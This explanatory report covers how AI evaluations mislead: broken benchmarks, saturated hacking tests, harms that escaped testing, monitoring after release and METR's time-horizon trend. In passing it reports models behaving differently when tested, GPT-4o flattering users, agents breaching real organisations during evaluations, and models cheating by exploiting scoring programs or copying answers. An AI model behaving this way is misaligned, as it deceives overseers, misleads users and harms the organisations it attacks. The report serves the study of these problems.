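The best score suggests that errors in the benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 10 points from broken tasks. Those points could come from weak marking, lucky guesses or contamination. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test.

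OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so outside checks are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who separately audited the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved fairly. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, also contained errors. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, once estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

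Those 147 problems made up 42% of the benchmark, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements. The corrections raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. The faulty version had therefore understated how much mathematics the models could do, but it was still useful for comparing them.

These audits also show that AI systems can now help find mistakes that human reviewers missed, which OpenAI thinks makes flawed benchmarks easier to detect than they were even recently. But human reviewers still found more broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than the AI-assisted review did.

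### Saturation of danger tests

Tests of hacking ability have become too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of cyber tasks that each require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. Only six tasks in the set would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

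AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens even though it knows this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI accepts weak elicitation so that it can still compare results over time.

Public tests can also be too easy to measure the full extent of a system's abilities. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, described the public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025. He said his company's AI agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so Slater has an interest in the claim, but later results partly support it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test, and describes this as the most the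 test can measure.

Some harder tests still distinguish between models. According to figures from OpenAI that the software developer Simon Willison collected, Astra scored 42.4% on a test called ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% and Astra scored 100%, so a future model could be much better than Astra at hacking and still get the same score.

A perfect score on a test for a dangerous ability is already a warning. But a saturated test makes the strongest systems look weaker than they are, because their scores cannot rise any further. Harder tests help, but they are expensive to make and may soon be saturated too. AISI has few timings from human experts even for its six longest tasks, which makes it harder to judge how difficult those tasks are.

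### Missing coverage

Even a difficult test covers only part of what matters. AISI notes that its cyber tasks involve only some of the skills that real attackers need. If a model were good at a skill the tasks leave out, the results would understate the danger.

AISI also runs longer tests in which a model attacks a simulated company network, but these could overstate what the model can do. The newer of two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed one simulation, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and another, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Both networks are small and have no active defences, and the model starts with access to them. A real company may have staff and software that detect and stop an attack. Success in these simulations shows that a model can plan and carry out a long series of steps, but AISI doesn't claim to know how well the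 model would do against a defended network. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests.

Red-teaming, in which people search for a system's weaknesses, can cover more because the testers can change their approach as they go. Bengio and colleagues point out that the results still depend on who is on the team, how many attacks they try and what tools the model has.

Developers also choose which risks to test for. Most of the safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues examined focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and systems that act on their own. A minority also address other harms, such as large-scale discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children. If nobody tests for a risk, a reader could mistake the lack of bad results for good news.

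Even a test with good coverage can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

### What a weak test does and doesn't show

These errors can make a system look either more or less capable than it is, so a weak test is not by itself evidence of hidden danger. AISI's cyber work has examples of both. A low token limit understates what a model can do, while a network without defenders makes an attack easier than it might be in practice. If a test has both features, nobody can tell from its score alone whether the real danger is higher or lower than the score suggests. If a test is completely uninformative, a pass gives no reason to change an estimate of the danger in either direction.

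Which error matters more depends on what the test is for. If a company wants to show that its product is useful, leaked answers are the greater concern, because they make the product look better than it is. If it wants to show that a model is not dangerous, weak elicitation, which fails to bring out everything the model can do, is usually more serious. The errors in FrontierMath lowered the scores but barely changed the ranking, so they did little harm to comparisons between models.

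| Source of error | How it usually makes a system look | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Weaker; stronger if testers give more help than real users would have | Try several setups and budgets, and report how the score changes |
| Poor construct validity | Either | Define the ability precisely and compare results with real work |
| Faulty tasks | Weaker if marking is too strict, stronger if it is too lenient | Have people and AI systems check tasks, especially ones that models often fail |
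| Leaked answers | Stronger | Keep some tasks private and check whether models already know the answers |
| Saturation | Weaker, for the strongest systems | Add harder tasks before scores reach the maximum |
| Missing coverage | Weaker if the test omits relevant skills, stronger if it omits real obstacles | Test more skills and add realistic obstacles |
| Different behaviour in tests | Often safer than it is | Monitor the system in real use |

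## Which harms escaped the tests, and how did they come to light?

Flaws in a test matter most when people trust the result and a harm then reaches the public. In the best-documented cases, developers had tested their systems and got good results, but nobody had measured what went wrong. Users, outside researchers or the developers themselves noticed it anywhere from a few days to several years later.

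### Tests that shared the system's mistake

One of the clearest cases, which predates today's chatbots, involves software that gives every patient a risk score. Many health systems in the United States use these scores to choose which patients with complicated health problems get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates from the late 2010s, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

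*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The tool automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

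The tool predicted the cost of patients' care without using their race, and its makers treated that cost as a measure of need. But because of unequal access to care, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Accurate forecasts of Black patients' costs therefore understated how sick they were.

The cost forecasts were accurate. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so checking the forecasts would have found little sign of bias. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Both the evaluation and the tool used cost as a stand-in for health, and a poor one, so the evaluation could not reveal the problem.

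The tool referred many patients to doctors for a decision, which provided a second safeguard, but the doctors corrected little of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have made the share 18.3%, and picking the sickest in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers could find the bias because they had the tool's inputs and predictions, along with records of what later happened to the patients, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 2013 to 2015, and their paper appeared in October 2019, so the bias had existed for years before the public learned of it. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A fairly simple change, making the tool predict a mixture of health and cost, reduced the bias by 84%.

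OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

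Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests, mostly of whether the model would help with malicious requests. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried the update. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage the behaviour.

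Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on its numbers instead of their impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. If users preferred flattery, their ratings could make the model more flattering in training and then make that change look like an improvement in the trial.

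The public release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback from users and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI describes only how the model behaved, not how many people acted on its bad advice. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when they are hard to quantify.

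### Problems that appear only in conversation

Sycophancy can also appear when a developer only wants a model to sound kinder. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and AI models, rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the result. They then compared each model with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment when they report that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

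The 10-to-30-point range is the paper's headline figure, and the average effects are smaller:

| What the user's message contained | Average increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 points |

Even the smallest of these changes is large, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Retraining itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers instead trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than before.

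A developer could easily have missed the change. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests from AdvBench at similar rates.

However, a developer could have detected part of the problem by putting standard benchmark questions to its model as ordinary chat messages. The researchers took their questions from popular benchmarks, and errors on the medical one, MedQA, rose by 8.6 points before they added any emotion or mistaken belief. Adding a sentence about the user's feelings would have revealed more of the problem.

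Ibrahim and colleagues made the warm models themselves and did not study members of the public using them. Their experiment therefore shows how a harm could get past some common tests, while a related harm did get past tests in the GPT-4o update.

People can also do badly with a model that does well alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a controlled study with 1,298 participants, gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%.

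The models had much of the medical knowledge, but the people who needed it did not get it. Neither medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure. The participants were working on invented scenarios, so the study measured the help people failed to get, not injuries.

Outside researchers found that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, often underestimated the urgency of medical emergencies. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a team at Mount Sinai wrote 60 cases, varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways and collected 960 responses. The system recommended delayed outpatient care in 52% of the cases that doctors agreed were emergencies, sometimes even when its explanation mentioned the warning signs.

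The Mount Sinai results appeared less than two months after OpenAI launched the product. They came from written cases, so they cannot show how many real patients delayed treatment. A test made up mainly of textbook emergencies could have missed the failures, which were concentrated in less obvious cases.

Developers have begun to say publicly that their usual tests don't capture enough of a conversation. Business Standard reports that Anthropic published a research paper on 13 November 2026 about the limits of tests that send a model one prompt and count refusals. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

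A low failure rate per message can also add up over a conversation. If a model gave a harmful answer to 2% of messages, and each failure were independent of the others, about a third of 20-message conversations would contain at least one. Real messages are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration. Anthropic recommends judging the whole conversation and failing the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

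High refusal rates can hide harm too. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and to have psychologists and other specialists help decide what a good answer is.

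Anthropic uses one AI model to play the user in conversations with the model under test. This is more realistic than a fixed list of questions, and because each conversation can develop differently, it should find problems that single prompts miss. But in the medical study, results with simulated patients did not predict what happened with real people, so simulated users may have a similar weakness. Anthropic also warns that AI judges can make mistakes, such as rating an answer that contains harmful information as safe because it includes a warning.

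### How long the 2026 intrusions took to surface

In 2026, AI agents from three developers were involved in intrusions into outside computer systems. One concerned a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Each case was disclosed or confirmed months after the first event.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Disclosure or confirmation | Total delay |
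|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Medicare portal) | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the US government | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic (several cases) | From April | — | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| Google | May | — | About 19 September | 16 to 20 weeks |

The total combines two delays with different causes. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 6 to 11 weeks to notice, depending on when in August it found out, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The dates for Anthropic and Google mark only the beginning and the end, so they don't show how much of the time passed before each company knew.

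Better monitoring can shorten the first delay by revealing intrusions sooner. The second delay depends on whether the developer is willing, or legally required, to tell others. The developer may need some of that time to find out what happened, but until it discloses the intrusion, the affected organisation may not know to check its systems.

Anthropic's cases had the clearest consequences. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The tests caused these harms, rather than failing to detect them, because the models could reach real targets.

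OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days but took at least six weeks to notice the Medicare intrusion. One likely reason is that very many people saw GPT-4o's responses and could complain about them, while an agent working alone may leave only a record that someone has to look for.

### Harms spread thinly over many people

Some harms are harder to spot than an intrusion, which has a date and a victim. They are small increases in something that already happens, and they can be large in total without any single case looking unusual.

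Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a certain medical emergency each year, and that bad advice from a chatbot raises this to 1.1 in 10,000. Among 500 million users, the advice would cause 5,000 extra emergencies a year, on top of the 50,000 that would have happened anyway. A doctor treating one patient usually couldn't tell whether the advice had caused the emergency. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 16 million users and 16 million similar people who did not use the chatbot.

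The health-care tool caused this kind of harm, because a patient who was not offered extra help had no way to know that an equally sick patient of another race had been. The pattern became visible only when researchers combined thousands of records and compared people with the same score. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores.

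Flattery is even harder to count, because people who enjoy it have little reason to complain. Many people also ask chatbots for private advice, and to measure its effect, researchers would need to know what they did next and what they would have done without it. Having many users therefore helps reveal obvious bad behaviour quickly, as with GPT-4o, but isn't enough to reveal its effects.

### Monitoring after release

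Someone has to look for these effects once a system is in use. In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement standards, published a report on how well people can do this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 papers and draws on three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

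Participants broadly agreed that monitoring is necessary, because tests before release mostly take place in controlled conditions and a model can respond differently to the same input. They agreed much less on how to do it. They described a lack of trusted standards and said it is often unclear what to monitor. A measure that is useful for one product may not work for another.

A model's developer may not know how people use it inside another company's product unless that company collects and shares that information. Activity records can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Employees may also use AI through personal accounts that their employer doesn't know about.

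More detailed records make it easier to find out who was harmed and how, but they also expose more of what people told the system. A summary that protects users' privacy may leave out details an investigator needs. For instance, someone studying whether a chatbot gives worse advice to sad users would need some record of users' feelings.

Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six types. One type, human factors, covers how people and systems affect each other, and flattery and confused medical conversations both fall largely under it. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Their report collects expert opinions and does not measure how many harms existing monitoring misses, so it is better evidence of where the obstacles are than of how serious their effects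 have been.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* draws a stronger conclusion from the NIST report, arguing that tests before release get far more money and attention than performance afterwards, which leaves little evidence of whether the earlier tests can be trusted. It also warns that monitoring can become predictable too, and proposes that independent reviewers regularly check whether each measure still tracks what it was meant to. NIST (2026) still lists more basic practical questions as open on the report's release page, such as how often to monitor and whether to monitor riskier systems differently.

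### Incident reports and the cases nobody has found

A problem found through monitoring or by a member of the public needs to be reported where others can learn from it. Aviation and medicine have long had ways to do this, but those for AI are still incomplete. Several public databases collect AI incidents, each with its own criteria, and experts don't agree on what counts as an "AI incident". The NIST report cites research that identifies the lack of a central body to receive reports as a gap.

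Workshop participants also did not know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but this covers only some systems in one jurisdiction.

One participant observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This affects which harms enter the databases, because an AI agent that gets into a government website makes a good news story, while a slight increase in bad medical advice may not be reported. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore mean that AI systems are causing more harm, that more people are using them or that journalists are paying more attention.

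The known cases cannot show how many harms remain undetected. They were found because someone had unusual data, ran the right experiment or noticed something odd, and nobody knows how often harms occur when none of these things happens. The GPT-4o problem came to light in three days, but that may not be typical, because harms that are still hidden have no detection time to include in an average.

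Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists. If one database had 50 incidents and another had 40, with 20 in both, the simplest estimate of the total would be 50 × 40 ÷ 20, or 100. Since the two lists together contain 70 different incidents, about 30 would be missing. But this works only if the lists are compiled independently and every case has a similar chance of being found. Two databases that rely on the news would tend to contain the same well-publicised incidents, so the calculation would underestimate how many were missing.

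## How fast is AI advancing, and how well can anyone tell?

If a safeguard takes a year to build, work on it has to start a year before AI systems gain the ability it guards against. Companies and governments therefore need to know how fast AI systems are improving, as well as what they can do now. Newer systems clearly do better than older ones, but the rate of improvement is harder to measure because the scale has to keep working after systems become hundreds of times more capable.

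METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built the best-known scale of this kind. The scale measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on a set of computer tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks take from seconds to many hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

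An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating. METR plots the agent's success against task length and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. That figure refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about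 a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that how long a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR's explanation is that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

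### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon (27 minutes) is much shorter than its 50% horizon (4 hours 49 minutes) because the fitted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Between those two lengths, task length doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%), so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed about 60% of the time on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon, and about 40% of the time on tasks twice as long as that horizon.

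If we extend the same curve to 99% success, the horizon shrinks to about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 7-second figure therefore illustrates how far a 50% horizon is from reliable work, and shouldn't be treated as a real estimate.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's graph does not address reliable performance at all. He is right if the question is whether a company can hand work to an AI system without checking it. But a 50% success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less than that, since GPT-5 failed every time on many tasks near its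 horizon.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The choice between them therefore greatly affects estimates of what a system can do today, but has much less effect on estimates of how fast systems are improving.

### How the trend depends on the starting year

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The horizons' doubling time depended heavily on which years of data METR included. The last column of this table uses those doubling times to calculate how long it would take for the horizon to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

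| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 665 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | about 440 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 300 days |

Going from 16 to 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. Multiplying 3.4 by each doubling time gives the number of days the increase would take if that rate continued unchanged. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will continue, so the results are not forecasts.

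The fastest and slowest estimates differ by about a year. If a safeguard for month-long tasks takes 500 days to build, it would be ready more than five months early at the slowest rate of progress, but about 200 days late at the fastest.

The estimate is uncertain even within a single window. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so the same calculation gives a range of about 360 to 545 days.

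A longer window includes more models, so a single unusual result matters less. But its older data can mislead because developers have changed how they make models. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* how developers began to use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve models' reasoning. This brought large gains in 2025, mostly without larger training runs. The change is a reason to use recent data, but a recent window contains few models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, only six data points supported the idea.

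The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace of progress. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on its new one. The models had not changed, though METR re-tested only some of them. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but nobody can say that 131 days is right and 165 was wrong.

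### Problems with the human times

How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for relying on a small, biased sample of people and using contrived tasks. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, for example, and none involves working with or competing against anyone else. Few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR acknowledges these differences from ordinary work. It also thinks its task times are probably too long for experts, because a contractor who has never seen a project takes longer than someone who works on it every day.

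Some of these errors would affect the horizons without affecting the trend. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would be half as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong, though, if the percentage error changed with task length. That could happen because METR averages only the times of people who finished. On a hard ten-hour task, the slower people may give up, which would make the task look shorter than it is.

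Witkin concludes that time horizons are almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten people. This is a fair warning against using them to predict AI's effects on society, but it is too harsh as a judgment of the measure overall, which can still show that one system handles longer software tasks than another.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, at work including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends. But the time horizons differed greatly between domains, and much of the data was less reliable than METR's own.

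### When models outgrow the tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. That earlier estimate was twice the previous leader's and encouraged talk of faster progress. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the result was only slightly above the existing trend at 50% success, well within the margin of error, and about on trend at 80%.

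Claude Mythos Preview had a longer time horizon still, but METR could report only that it was "at least 16 hours", because just 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Marcus replies that the task set had plenty of room left at higher success rates. This is a good point, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours, which METR could still measure fairly well. The set was therefore still useful for measuring what the strongest models can usually do, though no longer for measuring what they can sometimes do.

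In June 2026, METR found that cheating could affect the result even more than the choice of tasks. An AI agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating attempts. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, which would take more than a year even at the fastest rate in the table above.

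Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to take weeks away from their jobs to take part.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new task set includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person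 about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days in METR's January table. In April, Lee calculated that week-long tasks would come within reach sometime in 2027 if horizons doubled every six or seven months. They seem to have come within reach in 2026, which fits the faster trends better. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and these figures come from press reports.

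The November update also found clear weaknesses. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on tasks that require judgement.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Most benchmarks stop being useful sooner than METR's tasks because their questions cover a narrower range of difficulty. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months.

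These are the best scores on three benchmarks at different times:

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of broad knowledge | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) | about 3 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) | just over a year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

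The two Tier 4 scores come from slightly different sets of problems, the original 50 and the 43 that remained after Epoch AI corrected errors in the set. The corrections can explain only a small part of such a large rise. GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 97.6%, later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Someone who looked only at scores on the MMLU benchmark would think that AI progress had nearly stopped, because the benchmark is saturated. Lee explains that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Models since 2024 have scored between 88% and 93%, too narrow a range to show how much they have improved.

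Hacking tests have also quickly become too easy to rank new models. Constantin quotes a warning in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Each replacement test can rank new models again, but a score of 40% on the new test has no obvious relation to a score of 90% on the old one. Long-term comparisons therefore need some way to link scores from different tests.

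### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Epoch AI compares scores across different tests by using models that have taken more than one. If an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, their scores cannot be compared directly. But if a third model took both, its results show how much harder the hard test is, so Epoch AI can place the other two models on the same scale.

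The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for many models and benchmarks at once. It assigns each model an ability, and it assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability increases. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. Epoch AI then converts the abilities into index points.

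Because researchers can add new benchmarks to the scale as old ones saturate, the index can track progress for longer than any single test. It also depends less on the peculiarities of any one test. However, if most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, the index will mostly reflect those skills, no matter how many benchmarks it includes.

A higher score on Epoch AI's index means a model can be expected to do better on the kinds of benchmarks the index includes. The score is not a percentage of human intelligence or of the jobs a model could do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff. All six, including the two at the top of the index, fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

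The size of an index point is a convention, like the size of a degree of temperature. People compare points with other measures to give them a practical meaning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. This rule describes past models and might not hold for future ones.

### The objection about units

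Some critics think most graphs of AI progress have a more basic flaw, often called the "Y-axis problem". The vertical axis shows test scores, and a ten-point gain in one part of the scale may represent much more progress than a ten-point gain in another. The scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose that three models appear a year apart. The first can solve only easy problems, the second can also solve medium ones, and the third can solve hard ones as well. Two test makers each write 100 problems:

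| | Test with 10 easy, 80 medium and 10 hard problems | Test with 10 easy, 10 medium and 80 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 10% |
| Second model | 90% | 20% |
| Third model | 100% | 100% |

The same models seem to make a huge leap and then slow down on the first test, but to progress slowly and then make a huge leap on the second. The sharp rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 could partly reflect this effect, because models tend to start solving problems of similar difficulty at about the same time.

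The index reduces the problem by estimating how difficult each benchmark is, but can't remove it. Researchers could stretch the upper part of the index's scale without changing the order of the models, and steady growth would then look like acceleration. A smooth stretch can turn a straight line into a gradual curve but can't create a sudden break, so a sharp change in a long trend is better evidence of a change in pace than a gentle bend.

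Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

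METR's hours are a more natural unit than a percentage of problems solved, because people already use hours to plan and pay for work. But moving from 1-hour to 2-hour tasks may not require the same improvement as moving from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks. For example, each doubling might become easier if a system learned to notice and correct its own mistakes.

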